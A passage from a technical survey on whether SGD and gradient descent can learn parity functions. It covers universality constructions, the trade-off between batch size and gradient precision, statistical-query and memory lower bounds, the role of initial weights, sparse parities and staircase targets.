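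The network records each input through which paths it opens. It has one memory weight for each combination of training step, input bit and bit value, and each step opens the n paths that match the current example. For 30-bit parities and 40 examples, this takes 2 × 30 × 40 = 2,400 memory weights. After the storage phase, the computing part can run elimination on all 40 examples whenever a new input arrives.

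Abbe and Sandon also describe a network for parities that stores only n examples. Its output is always +1 or −1, and the gradient of the squared loss is zero whenever the output is correct, so the network can store an example only when its output is wrong. It therefore guesses the label at random, prepares to store the input with the guessed label, and outputs the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient step stores the example with its correct label. If the guess is wrong, the output is right and the memory doesn't change, so about half of the examples are lost.

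When a new input is a sum, modulo 2, of stored inputs, the computing part adds their labels and outputs the result. For n = 30, the memory needs 930 bits for the examples and 5 for a counter, and it fills after about 63 examples on average. Estimating a single population gradient accurately enough to detect the target took about a billion examples.

### Batch size against gradient precision

Averaging over a batch mixes the examples. Abbe and colleagues showed that whether the construction still works depends on how the batch size b compares with the gradient precision ρ.

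| Batch size | At ρ = 2⁻¹⁰ | At ρ = 2⁻²⁴ | What SGD can learn efficiently on a suitable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| b below 1/(8ρ) | below 128 | below 2.1 million | whatever any efficient algorithm learns from examples |
| in between | in between | in between | at least what SQ algorithms learn; nobody knows how much more |
| b far above log(n)/ρ² | far above 1 million | far above 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | only what SQ algorithms learn |

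A precision of 2⁻²⁴ is about the rounding error of 32-bit numbers near 1, and at that precision ordinary batches are small enough for SGD to imitate any efficient learner. At 2⁻¹⁰, a batch of 1,000 falls into the range where it is unknown whether SGD can do this. The upper threshold of that range includes a constant that the theorem does not specify and a logarithmic factor that depends on training length and network size. For a million weights and 100,000 steps, the logarithmic factor alone raises the threshold from one million to about 30 million examples per batch.

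The lower threshold comes from a simple fact about averages. If a query asks a yes-or-no question about each example, its average over b examples is a multiple of 1/b. When the error is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact count. Exact counts are enough to extract a complete example, if we treat the label as one more bit:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
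2. Take a fresh batch. Count the examples that begin with the prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a one there.
3. If no example matches the prefix, repeat step 2.
4. If exactly one matches, the counts for the later positions are all 0 or 1 and spell out the rest of it. Stop.
5. If several match, extend the prefix by a 0 or a 1, with probabilities proportional to the number of matching examples that continue each way. If the prefix is now a complete example, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

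With batches of 100 and uniformly random bits, about 50 examples match a one-bit prefix and 25 match a two-bit prefix, so typically about one is left after six or seven bits. The random choice in step 5 ensures that the extracted example follows the original distribution. Extracting each example takes, on average, a number of batches proportional to n, and any learning algorithm can then use the extracted examples as its training data.

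The procedure works only because it can get answers to several questions about the same batch. In an earlier model by Ke Yang, the learner gets the answer to only one yes-or-no question per batch. Yang proved that learning this way is strictly weaker than learning from examples, even when the answers are exact. SGD does not have this limitation because a gradient has one entry per weight, all computed from the same batch.

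A gradient step can also store the answer to a query. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and the model is f(x) = 1 − wφ(x), with w starting at zero. The model initially outputs 1 for every input, so only the examples labelled 0 contribute to the gradient. With half the squared loss and a learning rate of 1, one step sets w to the batch average of φ(x), with the examples labelled 1 counted as zero. Starting from an output of 0 instead gives the corresponding average for label 1. The rest of the network can use the stored answers to choose the next query.

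The same device lets SGD simulate any SQ algorithm at any batch size b. With a gradient precision of τ/16, SGD repeats each query over enough batches that the sampling error of the averaged answers falls below the tolerance τ. Conversely, when b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², the batch average and the population average differ by much less than ρ, so an SQ algorithm with tolerance ρ/8 can reproduce the whole training run.

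GD on a fixed training set of m examples computes every gradient from the whole set, so larger sets require finer gradient precision ρ. If ρ is below 1/(8m), GD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples. At ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, the limit is 128 examples, which is enough for 100-bit parities because about 110 examples determine the hidden subset. At the same precision, SGD can use any number of examples, as long as each batch stays small.

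Abbe and colleagues can reduce full-batch GD to SQ algorithms only if the number of training examples, m, is larger than roughly the number of steps times the number of weights, divided by ρ², where ρ is the gradient precision. For a million weights, 100,000 steps and ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, this is about 10¹⁷ examples. The parity bounds for population gradients therefore do not automatically apply to GD on a training set of realistic size. It is an open question whether GD at a fixed precision can always learn more than SQ algorithms can, given a large enough network and enough steps.

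### How much memory parities require

All these constructions store examples in the weights, and elimination has to store about n examples of n bits each. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm that learns an n-bit parity by reading each random example only once needs either an exponential number of examples or at least n²/25 bits of memory, which is within a constant factor of what elimination uses. Trying every subset takes little more than n bits of memory but exponentially many examples. The theorem is not limited to statistical query algorithms and does not rely on any unproved assumption.

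*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) outlines a later version of the proof. It considers a single memory state that substantially narrows down the candidate subsets. A random example brings the learner noticeably closer to that state only with probability exponentially small in n, and reaching it takes a number of such examples proportional to n. The chance of ever reaching the state is therefore about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c > 0. A learner with little memory has too few states for these chances to add up to a significant probability.

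A neural network's memory includes everything that training keeps from one example to the next: the weights, the running sum of the gradient within a batch, and any other numbers the optimizer stores. For n = 1,000, Raz's bound is 40,000 bits, or 1,250 numbers of 32 bits each. But the standard two-layer network that represents a 1,000-bit parity has about 3,000 hidden units, which means about three million weights if each unit is connected to every input. Raz's bound therefore rules out very small networks but can't explain why networks of ordinary size fail.

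Training usually goes through the data several times, which Raz's theorem does not cover. Lyu and colleagues extended it to any constant number of passes in the same order. The constants get worse quickly, and for three passes the memory bound is n² divided by more than 10⁵⁰, so the theorem describes how the memory requirement grows but not how much memory is needed at practical sizes. Extra passes help a little, since memory on the order of n²/log q is enough with q passes.

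Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD needs exponentially many steps to learn parities if each step changes too little memory. This holds when each weight stores on the order of log n bits and each step updates far fewer than n/log n weights, no matter how many weights the network has. Updating on the order of n weights per step is enough for their construction.

### What this leaves for a separation

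A superpolynomial separation between SGD and another efficient algorithm can hold for every polynomial-size network and every initialization only if no efficient SQ algorithm learns the class, because SGD on a suitable network can imitate any SQ algorithm. The gradient precision ρ must also be coarse relative to the batch size b. When b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient competing algorithm, so no class gives a superpolynomial gap.

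Parities satisfy both conditions when gradient descent uses large batches and coarse gradients. If SQ algorithms learn a class efficiently, a separation has to be polynomial or apply only to certain architectures or initial weights. The same restriction applies to parities when the gradients are fine and the batches are small.

The universality theorem does not make SGD more powerful than the algorithms it simulates. It is believed that no efficient algorithm can learn decryption functions, so SGD is not expected to learn them either. The theorem also applies only to networks built for this purpose, not to arbitrary networks.

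### SQ bounds that predict too much difficulty

SQ bounds do not formally cover SGD with small batches, but researchers often use them as a guide to it, reasoning that a practical learning method should tolerate small errors in its averages. Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, collect problems where the bounds are misleading even for simple gradient methods.

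In one of these problems, the learner receives random d × d matrices whose operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, is at most 1. It has to estimate their mean to within ε in the same norm. *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries* (2019) shows that SQ algorithms can do this with polynomially many queries and a tolerance of about ε/√d, and a matching lower bound shows that they cannot tolerate much more. A tolerance of τ usually corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, which suggests that the learner needs about d/ε² matrices, but averaging about log(d)/ε² is enough. Increasing d from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the SQ estimate by 1,000 but only doubles the number of matrices needed.

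SGD can compute this average without a special network. If the loss for a matrix X is −trace(WX), the gradient with respect to W is −Xᵀ, which doesn't depend on W, so each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ to W. If W starts at zero and the learning rate is one over the number of examples, W equals the transpose of the average after one pass through the data.

The SQ estimate is too high because it allows the worst possible errors. Take d = 1,000 and suppose that every entry of the estimated mean is off by 0.001. If all the errors have the same sign, they form a matrix of operator norm 1, as large as anything the learner is trying to estimate. If the signs are independent and random, the norm is only about 0.06. Errors from random sampling are much closer to the second case.

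Tensor PCA, the problem of recovering a hidden direction from noisy arrays of numbers, shows a similar discrepancy. In its simplest form, each example is a d × d matrix vvᵀ plus independent standard Gaussian noise in every entry, where v is an unknown unit vector. Averaging N examples reduces the noise to an operator norm of about 2√(d/N), while the signal vvᵀ keeps norm 1. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to find v, and gradient methods succeed with that many. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA* (Rishabh Dudeja and Daniel Hsu, 2020) proves an SQ bound that predicts d². For d = 1,000, the bound predicts a million examples, but a few thousand are enough.

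Barzilai and Shamir trace this error to the starting point, which for gradient methods on this problem is typically close to the origin, where the gradient is small. An adversary who may change each answer slightly can set such a gradient to zero and hide v completely, but real sampling noise does not cancel the signal so precisely. Barzilai and Shamir also give a classification example in which the label is a single input coordinate and SGD needs exponentially fewer examples than an SQ bound suggests.

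In each of these examples, the SQ bound allows a polynomial-time solution and only overestimates how many samples it needs. None of them shows SGD on a standard network solving a problem that SQ bounds rule out in polynomial time. They are therefore stronger evidence against using SQ bounds to estimate sample size than against using them to judge whether a problem is feasible.

For tensors with more than two indices, the number of examples needed also depends on the gradient method. When the signal has a fixed strength, several efficient algorithms recover the direction in an order-k tensor from about d^(k/2) examples, while many analyses of gradient methods guarantee success only from about d^(k−1). For k = 4, these numbers are d² and d³. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) describes a gradient method that comes close to the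 smaller number by normalizing its steps and using more parameters than the problem requires.

Some bounds also apply to gradient descent without treating its errors as adversarial. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2022) bounds what any algorithm for tensor PCA can do given its memory, its number of examples and its number of passes over them. Gradient descent keeps little in memory between passes, so it needs more passes when examples are scarce. These bounds show that gradient descent is slow on such data, but not that it fails, because they do not rule out polynomial-time solutions.

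### How artificial the universal networks are

The networks in the universality theorem are unlike those people train in practice. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that many of their choices are unreasonable and that running an algorithm directly is much more efficient than having SGD imitate it. In the version that tolerates noise, the learning rate is a constant, independent of n, of about 2 × 10⁸³. Practitioners typically use values well below 1.

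Abbe and colleagues likewise warn against using their theorems to explain why deep learning succeeds. They cite work by Eran Malach and others showing that even a mild restriction on the initial weights, such as requiring the untrained network's output to be close to zero, can considerably change what gradient training can learn.

One of Abbe and Sandon's own theorems also supports the reply. They add random noise to the initial weights and to every update, then reduce the learning rate while increasing the number of steps in proportion. If the derivatives of the loss stay within a fixed bound, noise much smaller than the updates is then enough to keep a polynomial-size network close to chance on parities. This result does not apply to their construction, because it takes large steps. The construction withstands noise of up to 1/(n²T) per weight and step for a run of T steps, which would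 already be enough to make GD on the population gradient fail.

Still, "artificial" is hard to define mathematically. Abbe and Sandon sketch how a network with more ordinary settings might do the same. Its memory weights would start at a local maximum of the loss, so a slight push in either direction would grow over many small steps until the weight settled. Most training steps would store nothing, giving earlier changes time to settle. This is only an outline, but it suggests that an enormous learning rate is not essential.

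Barzilai and Shamir propose a more specific criterion, the gradient condition number. It compares the largest possible squared gradient, taken with respect to the outputs of the network's first layer, with the average squared gradient in the direction where it is weakest. When this ratio stays moderate, they can prove lower bounds for plain SGD on some problems without using statistical queries. In the universal networks the ratio is infinite, because the gradients of certain units vanish once they have stored their data. The new bounds therefore don't cover the known constructions, but whether the ratio stays moderate in every network that people would consider ordinary is still open.

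## A single known parity: how architecture and initial weights decide

The bound for the class of all parities is an average over 2ⁿ possible subsets, so it does not determine whether gradient descent can learn any particular parity. A program can output a known target, such as the full parity (the parity of all n bits), without learning it from data. Yet ordinary networks fail to learn the full parity, as the experiment with 13 × 13 images showed.

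As with any fixed target, the outcome depends on the network and its initial weights, and some choices make the task easy. A network whose initial weights already compute the parity starts with no error. A less blatant choice is to start every weight in the first layer at 1. Nachum and Yehudayoff showed that gradient methods can then learn the full parity, which depends only on how many bits are on.

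### What the symmetry of training rules out

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, showed that if a fully connected network's first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution, a known parity of k bits is as hard for it to learn as an unknown one from the class of all k-bit parities. Every first-layer unit receives every input bit, so shuffling the positions of the input bits has the same effect as shuffling each unit's weights. The shuffled weights are exactly as likely as the original ones, so training succeeds with the same probability whichever k bits define the parity.

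To measure how varied the shuffled versions of a target are, take the fixed function that correlates best with them and call its average squared correlation A. For a parity of k bits, A is one divided by the number of k-bit subsets. Now run noisy GD for T steps with learning rate γ and noise of scale σ on each weight, and clip the gradient of the network's output to length R. The probability of ending with a squared loss more than ε below that of always answering 0 is at most

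γR√(TA)/(2σ) + A/ε.

For n = 100 and k = 50 there are about 10²⁹ subsets. With 100,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01, R = 1,000 and noise of 10⁻⁷, the chance of improving the loss by even 1% is below one in ten thousand. But there are only 100 subsets of 99 bits and one of 100 bits, so for these sizes the bound on this chance is far above 1 and rules out nothing.

If the initial weights are also as likely to be positive as negative, inverting some of the input bits makes no difference to training either. This second symmetry makes some functions hard even though shuffling their input bits does not change them. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's example is a function that equals 0 if the number of ones is even, 1 if it leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, and −1 if it leaves remainder 3. Inverting bits produces so many different versions of this function that A is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Neither symmetry makes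 the full parity hard, because shuffling does not change it and inverting bits can only swap its two answers.

Inverting bits also gives a hardness result for SGD on single examples, with no noise in the gradients. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all bits modulo 8, plus Gaussian noise. If SGD on a fully connected network with symmetric initial weights learned this known function in polynomial time, it would also learn every version with some bits inverted. That would solve learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard.

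Abbe and Boix-Adserà determine which targets such networks can learn to predict slightly better than the trivial answer does, when trained with noisy GD on uniformly random bits. These targets are the ones that have a non-negligible correlation with a parity of a few bits or of nearly all bits. For each of them, some two-layer network gains this advantage, so greater depth adds no further targets.

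Symmetry under shuffling and inverting cannot explain the failure on the full parity, since some networks with exactly these symmetries make progress on it. Gaussian initial weights are also symmetric under rotations, but the bound requires the input distribution to stay the same, and rotating a string of bits usually produces something that isn't a string of bits.

### Gaussian initial weights

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a bound that covers the full parity. They consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and the correlation loss, which is minus the average product of the network's output and the ±1 label. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity exactly has a loss of −1. For the exact parity, k + 1 hidden units are enough. All weights start as Gaussian random numbers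 of scale σ, and every step of GD adds fresh Gaussian noise of the same scale.

After T steps with learning rate γ, the loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (γ√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18).

The theorem applies when there are at least 30 input bits and k is at least 72 times the larger of ln(6mnσ) and ln(5mnσ²(T + 1)). For ordinary learning rates and noise levels, training therefore makes no real progress unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in k.

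The constants are far from tight. With 1,000 hidden units, 100,000 steps and σ = 0.01, the conditions hold for the full parity only at about 1,300 bits or more, while networks in experiments already fail at a few dozen. The noise added at every step is also as large as the initial weights, which is much more than practitioners would tolerate.

The proof starts from the gradient for one hidden unit with incoming weights w. Leaving out some factors and the unit's bias, this gradient is the average of p(x) over the inputs that switch the unit on, with all other inputs counted as zero, where p is the parity. A unit is on when w·x > 0, which amounts to a weighted vote among the bits. Mathematicians call such a vote a linear threshold function, and its correlation with a parity is one of its Fourier coefficients. For Gaussian w, Shoshani and Shamir show that the average square of this coefficient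 is less than 6e^(−k/4):

1. Write the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs x and y. The quantity to average is p(x)p(y) times the probability that a random w switches the unit on for both inputs.
2. This probability depends only on the angle between x and y. It equals (π − arccos(x·y/n))/(2π).
3. Expand it in powers of x·y/n. The product p(x)p(y) consists of k independent random signs xᵢyᵢ, and any power below k leaves at least one of them unmatched, so its average is zero.
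4. Show that the remaining terms are exponentially small. For the full parity of 31 bits, for example, the 31st power contributes its series coefficient times 31!/31³¹, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The result holds on average over w, but not for every w. If all the weights have the same size, the vote is a simple majority, and its correlation with the full parity shrinks only like 1/√n. At 101 bits the correlation is about 0.04, while the root-mean-square value for Gaussian weights is below 0.00001.

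Training might therefore drift into one of the rare regions with a strong gradient. To rule this out, Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with one in which every gradient with norm below e^(−k/18) is replaced by zero. The noise makes the two runs nearly indistinguishable. Until the altered run reaches a strong-gradient region, it is a random walk that favors no direction, and such a walk is very unlikely to reach one within T steps.

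This argument depends on the correlation loss. Under the squared loss, the hidden units influence one another, and their weights may stop being evenly spread over all directions. Shoshani and Shamir have a proof for this loss only when the network is a single ReLU unit. When k is even and at least 4, some choice of weights achieves a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but the loss under noisy GD stays exponentially close to 1. They conjecture that parities are also hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures.

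### Initial weights of plus or minus one

The exceptional weights all have the same size and are easy to choose on purpose. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity perfectly if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random.

Each hidden unit multiplies every bit xᵢ by its weight wᵢ and adds the resulting terms. The sum determines how many terms are −1, and therefore their product, which is the parity of x times the product of the weights. So the sum in every hidden unit determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on the unit's weights.

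A ReLU unit on four bits, with every weight equal to +1, outputs 4 on the one input without any −1, whose parity is +1. It outputs 2 on the four inputs with a single −1, whose parity is −1, and 0 on the other eleven. Its correlation with the parity is therefore (4 − 8)/16 = −1/4. Changing the sign of one weight changes the sign of this correlation but not its size.

With a suitable bias, the correlation in every unit is on the order of 1/√n for n bits. If the output weights start at zero, one step of GD sets each weight in proportion to its unit's correlation. On any input, each unit then pushes the output slightly toward the correct label on average, and with enough units the network labels all 2ⁿ inputs correctly. On the order of n⁴ ReLU units are enough, or n² if each unit's output is capped at 5. For n = 50, that is about six million or 2,500 units, up to constant factors. For parities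 that leave out one or two bits, the proof requires on the order of n⁶ ReLU units.

SGD also succeeds in polynomially many steps with any batch size. For the full parity, Abbe and colleagues extend the result to the hinge loss with both layers trained, and this version holds for every input distribution.

They then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the ±1 weights. The network still learns the full parity if s is at most a small constant divided by n. The abstract of the 2025 conference version extends this result to parities that leave out a few bits, but the proof covers only the full parity. If s is above some fixed constant, noisy GD with the correlation loss stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy. The theory does not cover values of s between these two thresholds.

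The proof of failure uses a quantity called gradient alignment. It is the squared difference between the population gradient for the true labels and the one for coin-flip labels, averaged over the random initial weights. Cross-predictability arguments average over targets instead, so they need a class. If the alignment is at most ε and stays so when the noise from training is added to the weights, accuracy after T steps is at most

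½ + T√ε/(2σ),

where σ is the noise in each gradient. For purely Gaussian initial weights and a parity of at least half the bits, ε is exponentially small in n. This theorem does not need the gradient noise to match the scale of the initial weights, as Shoshani and Shamir's does.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units on the full parity, using SGD with batches of 64 and the hinge loss. With 50 input bits, the network still learned to some extent at noise levels s = 0.1 and s = 0.2, well above what the proof covers, and accuracy fell as s increased. With 100, 150 and 200 bits, it did not learn at either noise level.

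The network also failed to learn the full parity of 50 bits when a fifth, a third or half of the initial weights were zero and the rest ±1, or when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Zero weights hinder learning because a first-layer unit with a zero weight on even one bit is uncorrelated with the full parity. For parities of three or five of the 50 bits, the choice between ±1 and Gaussian weights made no significant difference, because the difficulty there is finding the relevant bits.

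±1 weights don't help with a parity of half the bits either, because they have the same symmetries as before. This undermines an argument that learning a fixed target is hard. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) considers learning the distribution of random n-bit strings with a fixed parity. It appends n random bits to each string, notes that the parity now involves an unknown half of the 2n bits, and concludes that the original task must also have been hard. The argument assumes that adding random bits cannot make an easy task hard. This assumption is false for classification with ±1 weights, since a network can learn the parity of all n bits, but noisy GD fails on the parity of n bits out of 2n.

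### Flat saddle points instead of bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parities can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, which are a common explanation for failed training. A bad local minimum is a point where gradient descent gets stuck because every small change of the weights increases the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere.

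Tree tensor networks are trees of small tables of adjustable numbers. Each table combines the vectors from its branches and passes the result towards the root. The output is linear in each table and each input vector separately, but not in all of them together. If the vector (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a table of eight numbers can compute the exclusive-or of two bits, and a tree of n − 1 such tables can compute the parity of n bits. These networks can represent every parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary networks.

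Furman and colleagues call a setting of the weights minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. They prove that, for the squared loss over the whole distribution and any target the tree can represent, every local minimum that meets this condition is a global minimum with zero loss. The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem. Gradient flow, the limit of GD with infinitely small steps, preserves the condition. Even without the condition, every setting with nonzero loss has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

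The loss can stay almost flat for a long way along such a path. If every number in every table of the parity tree is ½, the network gives both answers the value ½ on every input. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss eventually falls in some directions. When n is a power of two and at least 4, moving the weights a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 bits and r = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻³³ times the constant, which may depend on n.

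The loss is flat because it can fall only when all n/2 tables at the bottom of the tree change together, and the product of that many small changes is tiny. Each table reads two bits. If any table is unchanged, the output does not depend on that table's bits, so it has no correlation with the parity.

Furman and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this saddle point or determine how long it would stay there. They also give examples in which relaxing their assumptions produces bad minima, and some ordinary nonlinear networks are known to have bad minima.

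## Parity of a few bits: slower rather than impossible

If only k of the n bits matter and k is known, there are roughly nᵏ/k! candidate subsets instead of 2ⁿ. The gradient signal is therefore stronger. Its squared length, averaged over the candidate targets, can be as large as G² divided by the number of candidates. For a fixed k, that is only polynomially small in n, and gradient descent can learn these sparse parities in polynomial time. But the exponent of the polynomial grows with k, while Gaussian elimination takes the same time for every k.

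### Four costs

If all labels are correct, every learner needs at least log₂(number of candidates) examples, as with full parities. Here that is less than k log₂ n. With ten more examples, almost certainly only the right subset fits. Exhaustive search can then find it by testing each candidate until a label contradicts it, which takes two examples on average for a wrong candidate. Elimination needs about n examples. For gradient training of an efficient network on uniformly random bits, the best proven result for general k needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

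| | n = 50, k = 3 | n = 100, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate subsets | 19,600 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Information limit | 15 examples | 44 examples |
| Elimination | 52 examples, 125,000 bit operations | 102 examples, 1 million bit operations |
| Exhaustive search | 25 examples, 39,000 checks | 54 examples, 3.5 × 10¹³ checks |
| Gradient training, n^(k−1) without constants | 2,500 examples | 10¹⁸ examples |

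When the parity depends on three of 50 bits, exhaustive search takes about as much computation as Gaussian elimination, and gradient training is practical. Only elimination is still easy when the parity depends on ten of 100 bits.

### Progress that the loss does not show

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to these rates, using two-layer networks of various widths, single neurons with unusual activation functions, and transformers. On small problems, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%. The time before the jump grew as n to a power proportional to k, and the growth became steeper for larger n, so extrapolating from small problems would underestimate the training time for larger ones.

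Barak and colleagues trace the learning to a gap between Fourier coefficients, which are a function's correlations with the various parities. They reject the explanation that SGD searches blindly, with random fluctuations moving the weights until they reach the right subset. Blind search would be consistent with the long flat stretch and would also take time n^(O(k)). They reject it partly because extra hidden units sped up training less than independent guesses would have.

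Suppose the label is the parity of three out of 50 ±1 bits, and a ReLU unit adds up all 50 with weight 1 and switches on when the sum is at least 8. Up to a common factor, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of the label times xᵢ over all inputs, with those that leave the unit off counted as zero. The label times xᵢ is the parity of two bits if bit i is one of the three relevant bits, and of four bits if it isn't. The unit's on-off threshold correlates much more with parities of two bits than with parities of four. The average is about 0.005 in size for each relevant weight and 0.0002 for each of the other 47, so a few hundred thousand examples are enough to tell them apart in a single gradient step.

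With smaller batches, the relevant weights grow gradually over many steps. The loss hardly changes during this time, because the network can predict the parity only once it responds strongly to all the relevant bits together. Progress can still be measured from the weights, because the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value rises throughout this period. Barak and colleagues also proved that SGD learns k-parities from about n^(k+1) examples with a network whose width depends on k but not on n.

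The length of the plateau depends partly on the optimizer. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) rescales each layer's gradient so that training moves at the same speed along all of the gradient's principal directions. In the paper's experiments on sparse parity, this greatly shortened the delay between fitting the training examples and predicting new ones. The proof is for a linear model, so it does not establish a smaller power of n for parities.

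### Closing in on the lower bound

Any statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries to learn a parity of k out of n bits at constant noise. The gradient on one example has n entries per hidden unit, so a network of fixed width would match this bound with n^(k−1) examples.

For k = 2 this means about n examples, and Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that standard SGD succeeds with about that many. The target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two unknown bits, and both layers of a ReLU network train at the same time on the logistic loss. When the number of examples is n times a power of log n, the error goes to zero as n grows. At first the network's output is tiny and the hidden units develop almost independently. In many of them, the part of the weights that matches the target grows exponentially. Later these units also acquire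 larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster and outgrow the others.

The information limit for two bits is only about 2 log₂ n examples. But Glasgow's training procedure behaves the same way when the inputs are rotated, and any learner with this property needs about n examples. Kou and co-authors also point out that Glasgow's theorem guarantees an error of ε only when n is at least exponential in a power of 1/ε.

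*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reached n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, for k up to order √n. Its hidden units raise the weighted sum of the bits, z, to the power k, and their weights start at ±1. The gradient for weight i depends on the average of z^(k−1) times the label times xᵢ. If bit i is relevant, the label times xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 bits, which occurs in the expansion of z^(k−1), so the average has size (k − 1)!. If bit i is irrelevant, the label times xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits, which cannot occur in that expansion, so the average is exactly zero.

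The remaining obstacle is sampling error. Since z is typically about √n in size, z^(k−1) fluctuates on a scale of n^((k−1)/2), and averaging this down to the size of the signal takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For n = 50 and k = 3, the sampling error falls to the size of the signal at about 1,900 examples. For n = 100 and k = 10, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples, which is well below n⁹ because of the constants but still far more than the 102 that elimination needs.

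Kou and colleagues use sign SGD, which changes each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Their version ignores gradients below a threshold and shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The irrelevant weights shrink toward zero, and training takes on the order of log n steps with large batches. Unusually, the activation function has to match k, which a practitioner would not normally know.

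A wider network can also need fewer examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) treats sparse parity as a trade-off between data, computing time, width and luck. In one of its results, each hidden unit starts with only s nonzero weights. The network then needs about (n/s)ᵏ units for some of them to cover all the relevant bits, but the number of examples falls to about (s/k)^(k−1)·n² log n. With n = 100, k = 10 and s = 20, that is about ten million units and 24 million examples, ignoring constants and the dependence on the error.

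Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, find a similar tradeoff between width and number of examples in a simplified model of training, where every gradient entry has a bounded error and the first layer does not change if all reported entries are zero. They define effective width as the number of linear degrees of freedom among the hidden units' outputs, so near-duplicates count only once. For nonnegative initial weights, effective width times the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1) before the target becomes detectable. A network needs only on the order of k units to represent a known parity, so most of the width is useful only for finding the relevant bits and could be removed after training.

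Architecture matters too, although its effect is hard to isolate. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of half the bits, which are not sparse but are short enough for training to succeed in some cases. The transformers handled wrong labels better but longer parities worse. When the number of training steps was fixed, giving them more distinct examples could lower their accuracy, because they fit the larger set more slowly. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and used a different learning rate and more regularization.

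### Wrong labels

Elimination fails when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, even if the parity is sparse. Exhaustive search for the subset whose parity disagrees with the fewest labels still works. At noise rate η it needs on the order of k log n/(1 − 2η)² examples and has to check about nᵏ/k! subsets. In 2012 Gregory Valiant published a faster algorithm that takes time about n^(0.8k) times a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). This lowers the exponent by a fifth but leaves it proportional to k, and researchers believe that every algorithm needs time n^(Ω(k)).

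Gradient training tolerates noise much as exhaustive search does. In one experiment by Barak and colleagues, a network learned a parity of 3 out of 50 bits with 49% of the labels wrong. At that noise rate, measuring a correlation takes about 2,500 times as many examples as with clean labels. For noisy sparse parities, then, Gaussian elimination loses its large advantage, and gradient training is slower than the best alternatives by at most a constant factor in the exponent.

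### Staircases

A parity gives no partial credit for an almost correct subset. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study what happens when the target does give partial credit. Compare x₁x₂x₃ with the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the bits are ±1 and the learner does not know which three of the n positions are involved. Both functions depend on three bits, and a learner with unlimited time needs similar amounts of data for each.

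For the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the label correlates with the single bit x₁, so SGD soon puts a large weight on it. The hidden units' responses then depend on x₁, which makes the gradient for x₂ much stronger through the term x₁x₂. Once the network has learned both bits, the last term does the same for x₃. This takes on the order of n steps, each using one fresh example. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label, so SGD has to find all three bits at once, which takes on the order of n² steps. For n = 100, the difference is 100 steps against 10,000, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

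The leap of a function measures the largest number of new bits that training must pick up at once. We can write the function as a sum of products of bits and order the products so that each adds as few new bits as possible to those already used. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds in the best order. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. Written intermediate steps can help a transformer learn parity for a related reason, since each step then depends on only a few new things.

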